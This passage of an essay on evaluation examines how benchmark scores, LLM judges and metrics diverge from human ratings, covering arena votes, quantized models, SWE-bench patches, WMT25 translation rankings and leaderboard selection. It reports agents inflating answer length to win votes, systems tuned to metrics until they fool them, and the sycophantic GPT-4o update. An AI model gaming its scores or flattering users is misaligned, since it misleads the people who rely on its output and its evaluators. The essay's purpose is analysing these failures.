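The number of models limits what each of these studies can establish. The last column gives the smallest correlation that would be significant at the 5 percent level if the models were independent.

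| Study and proxy | Models that people rated | Correlation | Needed to exclude chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, overall progress | 10 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Sainz and colleagues, Basque benchmarks | 21 | above 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Lillepalu and Alumäe, exams | 12 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Lillepalu and Alumäe, news summaries | 12 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Gan and colleagues, full audio benchmark | 7 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
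| *Language Equality has a Price*, dialogue games | 5 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

### Do benchmarks miss what matters, or do voters reward style?

When a benchmark and a panel disagree, either could be wrong. One reason to doubt the panel is that longer answers tend to win. In Huang and colleagues' first arena, the longer answer won 72 percent of the decisive votes. It won 57 percent when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81 percent when it was more than 6.7 times as long. A model's median answer length predicted its ordinary rating slightly better than its progress on 12 benchmarks did.

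LLM judges, like voters, may favour longer and more heavily formatted answers. With style control, the correlation for WildBench falls from 0.95 to 0.88 and the one for Arena-Hard from 0.85 to 0.70. With ten models, these drops could be chance, but they are also what a shared preference for length and formatting would produce. If judges and voters do share that preference, close agreement between them is weaker evidence that either recognised the better answer.

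Some agents noticed the pattern in the votes. One concluded that length was "the only lever" and changed its model's instructions and training answers to encourage longer replies. The DeepSeek model's median answer became more than eight times as long, and the model had the largest gain in human ratings. It gained 305 points on NVIDIA Instruct without style control and 172 with it, so the adjustment attributes 133 points to length and formatting.

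But longer answers can also be better. In the first arena, more than a fifth of the DeepSeek model's answers were under 150 characters, about the length of two short sentences, which is too short for many requests. Some models also did well without writing longer answers. Only five of the ten wrote more in the second round. The Step model gained 98 points with no change in length, and the Astra model cut its answers by two-fifths and kept its place. In the audio study, people complained about wordiness, perhaps because listeners can't skim.

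If voters disagreed with the benchmarks mainly because of a taste for length and formatting, style control should bring their votes closer to the benchmark scores. In the first arena, the correlation with overall progress went from 0.73 to 0.72. In the second, it rose from 0.19 to 0.30, which is still weak. Length, headings, lists and bold text therefore explain little of the disagreement, although voters may respond to tone or confidence, which style control doesn't cover.

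The evidence that benchmarks miss things is more specific. The missing "Answer:" lines, the Muse model's exhausted reasoning and the example requests in Basque all point to identifiable causes, and it is easy to see why users would react to each differently from the scorer. Style is the better explanation for the contest between the Astra model and NVIDIA Instruct. NVIDIA Instruct won 39 of their 65 battles and lost 18 in a short extra round, but the two are level with style control.

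These results don't show that voters chose the more accurate answers, because Huang and colleagues don't report checking the winning answers for errors. A panel can also miss harm that its questions don't bring up. The MiniMax model gained 68 points with voters, while its score on a test of help with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 24.5 (lower is safer).

Automatic scores tend to agree closely with human ratings when both assess the same property. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chat assistants misuse what they remember about a user, for example by bringing an old school experience into a medical answer or by agreeing with the user's stored opinions. An LLM judge counted the failures. Six people assessed eight of the models for the same faults, and they also gave lower rankings to the models with more failures, with correlations of about 0.9 in magnitude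 for both faults. Because these people weren't choosing the assistant they liked best, the result supports the judge as a detector of misused memories but gives little evidence about which assistant users would prefer.

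## When do equal scores hide different quality?

Two models can have the same benchmark score and differ in quality, because a score discards most of the information that went into it. On a 100-question test, there are about 2.9 × 10²⁵ ways to get exactly 70 questions right. A-weighting likewise discards information, so two sounds with the same dB(A) reading can differ in loudness.

A summary is meant to discard information, which does no harm when nobody cares about the lost differences. Discarding information is a problem when two things get the same score but people would rate them differently.

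### Two models with 70 right answers

Suppose models A and B each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. They may get the same 70 right. At the other extreme, each gets right everything that the other gets wrong:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 40 | 30 |
| A wrong | 30 | 0 |

One model is right and the other wrong on 60 questions. The number can't be higher, because every such question uses up one of the 30 mistakes that each model makes. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, prove the general rule. If both models have accuracy a, the share of questions that both get right, c, can be anything from max(0, 2a − 1) to a. The share on which exactly one is right is 2(a − c), so for accuracies of 50 percent or more it can reach 2(1 − a):

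| Accuracy of both models | Most questions on which only one is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 70% | 60% |
| 90% | 20% |
| 99% | 2% |

*Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs* (2026), a paper on program repair, describes the case in the first row, where two models that each have 50 percent accuracy on a yes-or-no task might disagree on every answer.

Mistakes can also differ in seriousness. If the 100 questions come from a pharmacy's helpline, model A's 30 mistakes might all concern opening hours and delivery charges, while ten of model B's concern doses. Both models score 70, but the pharmacy could only use model A. Giving serious mistakes a larger penalty helps, but it creates new ties. Under the formula that WMT25 used for two of its language pairs, five minor errors carry the same penalty as one major error, so a translation with five misplaced commas can tie with one that reverses the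 meaning of a sentence.

### Compressed models

Real pairs of models usually fall between these extremes, and researchers can see where by comparing compressed models with their originals. Developers often store a model's parameters with fewer bits, which is called quantization, so that it runs on cheaper hardware, then check that its benchmark accuracy has barely changed. Because the original and the copy answer the same questions, researchers can compare them answer by answer.

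*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared models compressed in several ways with their originals and counted flips, which are answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Accuracy usually stayed within 1 percentage point of the original's, but up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped.

The two kinds of flip nearly cancel, even though on a question with four options any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a changed wrong answer has only about a one-in-three chance of becoming right. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the model's margin, the gap in probability between its first and second choices. Compression adds small errors to the probabilities, and these mostly change the answer when the margin is small. Wrong answers tend to have smaller margins, so a larger share of them changes. In a 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B, 5.0 percent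 of the right answers changed and 13.2 percent of the wrong ones.

With those rates, a model that got 600 of 1,000 questions right would lose 30 right answers and change 53 wrong ones. If 40 percent of the 53 became right, it would gain 21. Its accuracy would fall only from 60.0 to 59.1 percent, although 51 answers had flipped between right and wrong.

Singh (2026) found the same thing on a larger scale in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, which collected 1,707 published comparisons between a model and a compressed version of it on one task. The models had 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. In 145 comparisons the two versions had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. The typical share of flipped answers was about five times the typical difference in accuracy.

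Singh also compared two compressed versions of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 1,000 GSM8K problems. Their accuracies were 74.28 and 73.70 percent, but between the first version and the second, 9.1 percent of the answers went from right to wrong and 8.5 percent from wrong to right. Both compression methods use a sample of text to decide how to round the model's parameters. In five of eight such comparisons, drawing a different sample reversed which method scored higher.

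A developer who wants to claim that two versions are equivalent therefore has to say how large a difference would still count as equivalent, and test enough questions to rule out a larger one. If the true difference is zero, Singh's formula for the number of questions is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

where d is the share of answers that flip and m is the allowed difference. The two constants set the risk of a false claim of equivalence at 5 percent and the chance of confirming a true one at 80 percent. For the two Qwen versions, d is 0.1766, and with an m of 0.02 the formula gives about 2,730 questions, nearly three times as many as the experiment used. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had stated an allowed difference in advance.

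In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) tested a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. An 8-bit copy got 49.5 percent right and a roughly 6-bit copy got 49.8 percent, but they gave different answers to 15.8 percent of the questions, a count that also includes changes from one wrong answer to another. Larger models generally change less. Dutta and colleagues found that 3 to 8 percent of answers flipped in 4-bit versions of Llama 2 70B.

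Flips alone don't prove that quality has fallen. The gains offset the losses on the benchmark, and someone using the model for the first time has no reason to prefer the original. The evidence of a real loss comes from longer answers. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade MT-Bench conversations and found that compressed models with many flips did significantly worse than their originals, despite similar accuracy. That suggests people would notice the difference too, but the judge was a language model and the compressed models are now old.

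Developers can also estimate how many decisions have changed without knowing any right answers. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) covers 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. It uses total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the original model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the copy gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the total variation is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1 + 0), or 0.1. The share of cases in which the model's first choice changed was typically 1.05 times the total variation, so an average of 0.1 means roughly one choice in ten has changed.

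### Four car seats

Adding up the items hides flips, even though each item was marked correctly. A measure can also leave out something that people perceive in every item. Toyota and the instrument maker Brüel & Kjær reported such a case in 2016. Toyota's trained assessors had found small but definite differences in ride comfort between four seats, and a blind test with more experts confirmed them. But ISO's weighted acceleration, the vibration dose value and Toyota's own method all gave nearly the same results for the four seats. The engineers would have concluded from the measurements alone that ordinary passengers couldn't tell the seats apart.

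The engineers considered whether the assessors were oversensitive or the measures too crude. They had six experts ride on the seats again and describe the vibration on scales such as rough to smooth and intense to slight. Intensity is close to what the existing measures capture. Roughness had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts' overall comfort ratings, so the engineers developed a measure of how much the acceleration varies over time, similar to roughness in sound. This measure, vibration roughness, had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the experts' ratings of the four seats.

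That correlation is weak evidence, because with four seats a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5 percent level, and the engineers had tried several measures on the same four. A second experiment offers better support. Nineteen people without special training rated 52 vibrations in a simulator, and vibration roughness predicted their preferences at least as well as ISO's measure, which did well only for the vertical motion of the seat cushion. The experiment doesn't show that those people would have noticed the differences between the four seats, but it does make it more likely that the experts were responding to something real.

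### Word order in translations

Translation researchers had an early warning about equal scores. In 2006 Callison-Burch and colleagues showed that many different orderings of a sentence's words can have the same BLEU score, including orderings that make no sense. BLEU counts how many runs of one, two, three and four words the output shares with a reference translation. Suppose the reference is "After the tyre hit the kerb the driver heard a loud bang":

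| Output | BLEU |
|---|---|
| The driver heard a loud bang when the tyre hit the kerb | 73.5 |
| The tyre hit the kerb when the driver heard a loud bang | 73.5 |
| The driver heard a loud bang the tyre hit the kerb when | 73.5 |
| The tyre hit the kerb the driver heard a loud bang when | 90.4 |

The first output is a good translation. It shares 11 of its 12 words with the reference, 9 of its 11 word pairs, 7 of its 10 three-word runs and 5 of its 9 four-word runs. Multiplying these fractions and taking the fourth root gives 0.735. The second output suggests that the bang came first, and the third is garbled, but both have exactly the same matches as the first.

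This happens because the output consists of three blocks: the part about the driver, the part about the tyre, and "when". The runs that cross from one block to the next don't match the reference, so reordering whole blocks breaks no matches. It can only add matches, as in the last row, where a garbled sentence scores higher than the good translation. Three blocks have six orders, and ten blocks have more than 3.6 million.

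Newer metrics have largely removed this weakness. Metrics trained on human ratings, such as COMET-22, and LLM judges assess the whole sentence, so they can penalise a reversed meaning and accept a paraphrase that shares few words with the reference. They still reduce a translation to one number, and LLM judges can also produce ties, as Claude 4 probably did at WMT25 by scoring in round numbers.

### Patches that pass their tests

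Programming seems better suited to automatic scoring, because a grader can run the code. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard benchmark for coding, contains 500 real problems that users reported in twelve open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and the report, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. As Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains, the grader then runs tests on the modified code. In a real project, a maintainer would also review the patch and decide whether to merge it into the project.

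METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had software maintainers review AI-written patches. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests (METR, March 2026).

Four active maintainers took part, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as usual, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch. It asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient.

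The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. Reviewers disagree about code, and standards change over time, so some of the rejected AI patches would probably have been accepted by another reviewer or at another time. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34 percent of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50 percent.

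METR's figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58 percent of the problems on average, and that maintainers would have merged about 23 percent. The unadjusted gap is 34.9 points. The adjustment raises the 23 percent to 33 percent and reduces the gap to 24.2 points.

The adjustment is reasonable, but it rests on only 47 patches. With so few, the true acceptance rate for human patches could be from about 55 to 81 percent, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points. METR's margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty. The gap is well above zero across that range, and it appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest.

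The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection:

- Code quality. The patch solves the problem, but it is wordy or doesn't follow the project's conventions.
- Damage elsewhere. The patch solves the problem but breaks other code.
- Core functionality. The patch doesn't really solve the problem, even though it passed the tests.

The grader gives a patch with any of these faults the same score as a flawless one. The mix of faults also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than Anthropic's models.

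This shows up when METR converts the results into a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time:

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
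| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

The last three models score nearly the same on the tests, but their time horizons based on the maintainers' verdicts range from 2 to 8 minutes. These individual values are rough, because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate. METR considers the large difference between the two columns of time horizons well supported. It is much less sure whether the gap between test results and maintainers' verdicts is growing over time, because that result disappears when only the leading model of each period is included.

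METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and revises, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The reviews also weren't fully realistic, because the maintainers lacked the automatic checks they normally use and may have recognised some of the human patches. All five models date from 2024 and 2025, and today's models are far stronger, so the 24 points shouldn't be applied to them. The study is still good evidence that a patch can pass the tests without being good enough to merge.

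### Tests that reject correct code

METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. In a check of 31 failed patches for 27 problems, it found only one problem where the tests had turned down valid work. OpenAI had already found many more. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and 59.4 percent turned out to have serious flaws:

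| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details of the solution that the problem doesn't mention | 35.5% |
| Tests check for additional features that the problem doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests import a function named get_annotation. That name does not appear in the problem description, so a patch that does the same job with a different function name fails.

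The 59.4 percent applies only to problems that a strong model had trouble with, which are the ones most likely to be faulty. Those faulty problems number 82, or about 16 percent of the benchmark. That is still higher than the earlier estimate, since *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) checked 40 problems and put the share at 5 to 10 percent. If the tests rejected more good patches than METR assumed, maintainers would have merged somewhat more of the models' work, and the true gap would be a little smaller than 24 points.

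A failed test can therefore mean that the code is wrong or that it is right in an unexpected way. A pass can also have more than one cause, since one model may work out the answer and another may remember it. OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce parts of the original fixes or problem descriptions for some tasks, so they must have seen these in training.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which it later audited. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, as in SWE-bench Verified, and others were so weak that incomplete work could pass. For 9.4 percent of the tasks, weak tests were the problem that the reviewing engineers chose most often, while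 OpenAI's AI-assisted review put the figure at 4.1 percent.

The best models had reached 80.3 percent on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, because the other tasks account for only 70 points. Some of those passes may have come from weak tests and others from lucky guesses about unstated requirements. Two models that score 80 percent could have quite different proportions of these two kinds of passes.

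### Building the maintainers' standard into the score

A benchmark can have maintainers write down in advance what they would accept, instead of having them review every patch. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, did this with FrontierCode, launched in June 2026. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that more than 20 maintainers of well-known open-source projects spent over 40 hours on each task, writing the criteria a patch has to meet.

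Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would not merge a patch that failed one. The others concern qualities such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria that it meets. The grading program runs tests, checks that the patch changes only what it needs to, and uses a language model to assess style. It also runs the tests written by the model being evaluated on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. A language model adapts the grading program's tests to each patch so that correct work isn't rejected over a function's name.

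One task was to write a function that prints warnings and use it for every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 called the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text as if the function had printed every line, so an ordinary test would pass either version. But if somebody later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go there. The maintainer had made consistent use of the function a blocking requirement, so the patch failed.

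Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has stricter criteria and larger tasks than version 1.1. Its tasks have 43 percent more blockers, and their reference solutions change 89 percent more lines of code. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which covers things a good developer would do without being told. For example, if a report mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a similar place, a thorough patch fixes both.

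| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The stricter version 2.0 of the benchmark clearly separates models that scored similarly on version 1.1. SWE-2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were within 5 points of each other and are now more than 21 points apart. Grok, Gemini and Muse Wonder were within 0.6 points of one another and are now spread over 4.3, though some of that spread may be chance. It is harder to say whether maintainers would separate the models the same way, because the tasks changed along with the criteria.

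FrontierCode is still a proxy, because a program applies the criteria that maintainers wrote. Lu and colleagues had each task's author try to earn a good score with deliberately bad code, then write a valid solution of a different kind to see whether the grader would reject it. They report 81 percent fewer false positives than SWE-Bench Pro. A direct test would be to have maintainers who didn't write the criteria review a sample of patches, as METR's maintainers did, and compare their verdicts with the scores. Patches of different quality can also still tie, since a nearly perfect patch that fails one blocker scores 0, the same as a patch that does nothing.

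### Four causes of equal scores

These cases have four main causes, and each calls for a different check.

| Cause | How unequal things come to have equal scores | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured dimension | People respond to something that the calculation leaves out | Have people compare things with equal scores |
| Averaging over items | Gains on some items cancel losses on others | Compare the results item by item |
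| Pass mark that ignores margin | Barely acceptable and excellent work both pass | Record how far each output is above or below the mark |
| Saturated scale | Nearly everything passes, or nearly everything fails | Use harder or easier tasks |

Saturation is easiest to overlook in a benchmark that used to work well. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months before OpenAI's audit. If about 16 percent of the problems were nearly impossible to pass fairly, the practical limit was around 84 percent, and even a much better model could have gained only about three points. The same problem occurs at the bottom of a scale. On the 50 hardest tasks of the first FrontierCode, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7 percent, which is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 writes better code.

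A score can hide differences in quality for more than one reason at once. Suppose a patch only just passes its tests and is also hard to read. Its score reflects neither fault, because the pass mark ignores the margin and the tests don't measure readability. Raising the pass mark by adding tests would catch the first fault but not the second.

Developers can find three of the causes without a panel, by publishing results for each item, recording margins or changing the difficulty. These methods don't reveal an unmeasured dimension, because nobody knows what to calculate until someone has noticed it. Blommer and colleagues learned only from listeners that some trucks sounded loose. Toyota's engineers could have calculated vibration roughness from the recordings they already had of how the four seats shook, but they didn't look for it until their assessors had described what they felt.

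## Does a score stay valid once systems are tuned to it?

Researchers usually test a score by comparing it with human ratings of existing outputs. Developers then use the score to choose between outputs or to train a model. This changes the outputs, so the score may no longer correlate with human ratings. People often call this Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control.

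### Choosing the best-scoring output

A simple model shows how much of a high score to believe. Suppose that each output's score is its quality plus an error,

score = quality + error

and that quality and error are independent, follow bell curves and average zero. If their variances are σ_q² and σ_e², then the expected quality of an output with score s is

expected quality = s × σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

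The fraction is also the R² between score and quality. If R² is 0.5, an output that scores 3 points above average is on average only 1.5 points better in quality, because a very high score usually includes some error in the output's favor.

If both variances are 1, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71, and the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring of 100 candidates scores about 3.55. Its expected quality is half that, about 1.77.

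Choosing by score is still worthwhile, since a candidate picked at random has an expected quality of 0. But it makes score comparisons with other systems unfair. Suppose another system produces one output per request, with an average quality of 2.2. The errors in its scores cancel out over many requests, so its average score is also 2.2. The first system averages 3.55 and looks better, although its average quality is only 1.77. Averaging over more requests doesn't help, because the selection favours errors that raise the score every time.

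The correlation also falls. The winners of many such contests all have high scores, which vary much less than scores did before selection. By the formula for range restriction, R² among the winners drops from 0.50 to about 0.16.

### When tuning raises the error

This model is optimistic, because more candidates always mean better quality. Now suppose that one output in 1,000 contains a phrase that fools the scorer into adding 10 points, and is otherwise ordinary. This barely affects a test on random outputs, where the correlation drops only from 0.71 to 0.69. A panel that checks 100 random outputs will most likely see no such phrase at all. A search for high scores is much more likely to find one:

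| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Score with the flaw | Quality with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 1.0 |

With the flaw, increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 1,000 doubles the winner's score but lowers its quality. Training can do more damage than selection, because a model rewarded for the phrase will learn to use it in every answer. If the phrase also makes the answers worse, quality can fall below its starting level.

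### Translations chosen by a metric

Translation programs often generate several candidates and use a metric to choose one. One common method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, scores each candidate against the others as if they were reference translations and keeps the one with the best average score. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use the term "metric interference" for cases where developers tune and evaluate a system with the same metric or a related one.

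They had one model translate from English to Chinese, first without any metric and then by choosing among 20 candidates with COMET-22 or BLEURT, two metrics trained on human ratings. Higher is better in every column:

| Method of choosing | COMET-22 | BLEURT | XCOMET | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric | 87.2 | 72.9 | 87.3 | 43.2 | 44.5 |
| COMET-22 | 88.4 | 72.6 | 88.0 | 39.8 | 40.2 |
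| BLEURT | 87.1 | 74.3 | 87.6 | 38.9 | 39.1 |

Translations scored highest on the metric used to select them. Their scores on the overlap metrics, chrF and BLEU, fell by several points. That alone doesn't prove the translations got worse, since overlap metrics penalise good paraphrases. But the relationship between the metrics also changed. When chrF stayed the same, COMET-22 still rose by almost 2 points on average. Under an earlier calibration, a rise that large would mean that people prefer the new system 95 percent of the time. Pombal and colleagues think that interpretation is untenable here, and found a similar distortion when they compared COMET-22 with human ratings.

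Developers often try to avoid the problem by choosing outputs with one metric and reporting another. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) chose translations with one metric and evaluated them with five others, plus a human evaluation for Japanese. The human evaluation is the more important safeguard, because metrics trained on similar data can share errors. In the table, XCOMET scores also rose when translations were chosen with COMET-22.

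LLM judges have the same weakness. When Prometheus 2 chose Chinese–English translations, its average rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET-22 score fell from 81.6 to 80.8. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier work in which models optimised for BLEURT produced absurd translations that BLEURT scored highly, the worse case described above.

### The automatic and human rankings at WMT25

The automatic ranking at the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation combined up to five measures: two LLM judges and three metrics trained on human ratings. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* warned that the ranking might favour systems that use quality metrics to choose among candidate translations. The organisers had included LLM judges partly to counter this bias, but some teams had used the same judging method to reward their systems during training.

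Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters, came first in the automatic ranking for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people later evaluated. In the official human ranking, it had a share of first place for only two pairs, English–Italian and English–Korean, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, suggest that Shy-hunyuan-MT fell because its developers had trained it with XCOMET and an LLM judge as rewards. The automatic ranking used a smaller version of XCOMET and the same judging method with different language models.

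English–Japanese had some of the largest moves. These are positions among the 18 machine systems that people evaluated:

| System | Automatic position | Human position | Human score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 7 | 79.9 |
| In2x | 2 | 12 | 77.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 1 | 85.8 |
| KIKIS | 6 | 13 (tied) | 76.2 |
| Algharb | 7 | 2 | 85.7 |
| Mistral Medium | 10 | 3 | 84.8 |

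Many neighbouring systems are too close to separate, but the gap between Shy-hunyuan-MT and Gemini is statistically significant. The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of about 0.63, so the automatic one was useful for finding weak systems but poor at finding the best. Using a metric doesn't always lower a system's rank. In2x and Algharb both used minimum Bayes risk decoding, and Algharb moved up five places.

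A cleaner comparison is between Cohere's Command A and CommandA-WMT, a version that the company tuned for the conference and that also used minimum Bayes risk decoding. People evaluated both in eight language pairs, and the automatic score preferred the tuned version in all eight. In five of them, people's ratings differed enough to give the two separate official ranks. The automatic score runs from 1 for the best system upwards, so lower is better:

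| Language pair | Automatic score, original → tuned | Human score, original → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 8.8 → 3.6 | 76.4 → 82.6 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 → 1.3 | 86.4 → 88.7 |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 → 3.9 | 84.0 → 86.3 |
| Czech–German | 4.8 → 2.1 | 86.8 → 85.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 → 4.1 | 74.0 → 34.6 |

People rated the tuned version higher in three pairs. In the other two, they rated it lower even though its automatic score improved, and the drop in Arabic was very large. Shy-hunyuan-MT, first in the automatic ranking for Arabic, got a human score of 3.2. The likely reason is dialect, since Kocmi and colleagues note that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian. Many metrics wouldn't detect this error because they don't take the target language into account. Tuning to such metrics could have pushed models towards the wrong dialect,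 but the results don't distinguish this from a simple failure to follow the task.

Shy-hunyuan-MT's high scores partly reflected real quality. It was the best of the smaller, openly released systems in ten language pairs, and people ranked it second among all machine systems for Russian and Czech. This fits the simple selection model, in which part of a tuned system's lead is real.

The automatic ranking also helped decide which systems people evaluated, and its results were final for the rest. A good system that nobody had tuned to the metrics could therefore have been left out of human evaluation. For the next edition, WMT (2026) planned human evaluation of all submitted systems except obviously broken ones, and no preliminary automatic results. Metric rankings still differed from human rankings in that edition. A table in *Hy-MT3* gives the largest XCOMET model a system-level agreement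 of 0.822 with human rankings, against 0.890 for chrF. Tuning to XCOMET could explain its lower agreement, but the table doesn't test for that.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Developers can also tune systems to human reactions. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

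*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and helpful. The update it discusses added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

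Before the release, the company ran three checks that bear on this:

- Offline evaluations, which are automatic tests of things like mathematics, coding and chat. The results generally looked good.
- A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. They seemed to like it.
- Hands-on testing by experienced staff. Some of them said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

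The A/B tests were probably a weak check because they were too similar to the training signal. OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and the update had just trained the model to get better feedback of that kind. If users tend to reward agreement, a more agreeable model scores higher both in training and in the test. This is metric interference, with people's reactions in place of an automatic metric. A larger test would have measured those reactions more precisely, but it wouldn't have shown whether the model was good for users.

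OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter account, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user who asks whether to quit a job may enjoy hearing that the plan is brilliant and press thumbs-up long before learning whether the plan was good. OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The new reward signal didn't include the expert testers' reactions, so those reactions were a more independent check. The testers also talked to the model at length and knew how OpenAI wanted it to behave. Like Toyota's seat assessors, they noticed something before anyone had a measure for it. But their warning was vague. They were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, which the release process didn't test for. OpenAI doesn't say how many testers had doubts, or how often testers had similar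 doubts about updates that turned out fine, so this one success doesn't establish how reliable such testers are.

It does support investigating when trained assessors disagree with favourable numbers. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, and to giving hands-on testing more weight. It also said it would add sycophancy to its evaluations. Testing for sycophancy catches the known fault, but systems can be tuned to any new score too.

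### Private testing on a human-preference leaderboard

Chatbot Arena's ratings come from people's votes, so developers can't tune to a flaw in an automatic metric, but they can still test many versions and publish the best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about 2 million votes and found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions under private names. Meta had tested 27 in the period before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a competitor on the leaderboard, and they write that the study grew out of their experience submitting models.

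Their argument is the selection model applied to ratings. If β̂ₖ is the estimated rating of version k, and the estimates contain random error, then

expected value of max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N) > expected value of any single β̂ₖ

for N of at least 2. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each rating comes from a fair sample of votes, which is no longer true when a company keeps only the highest.

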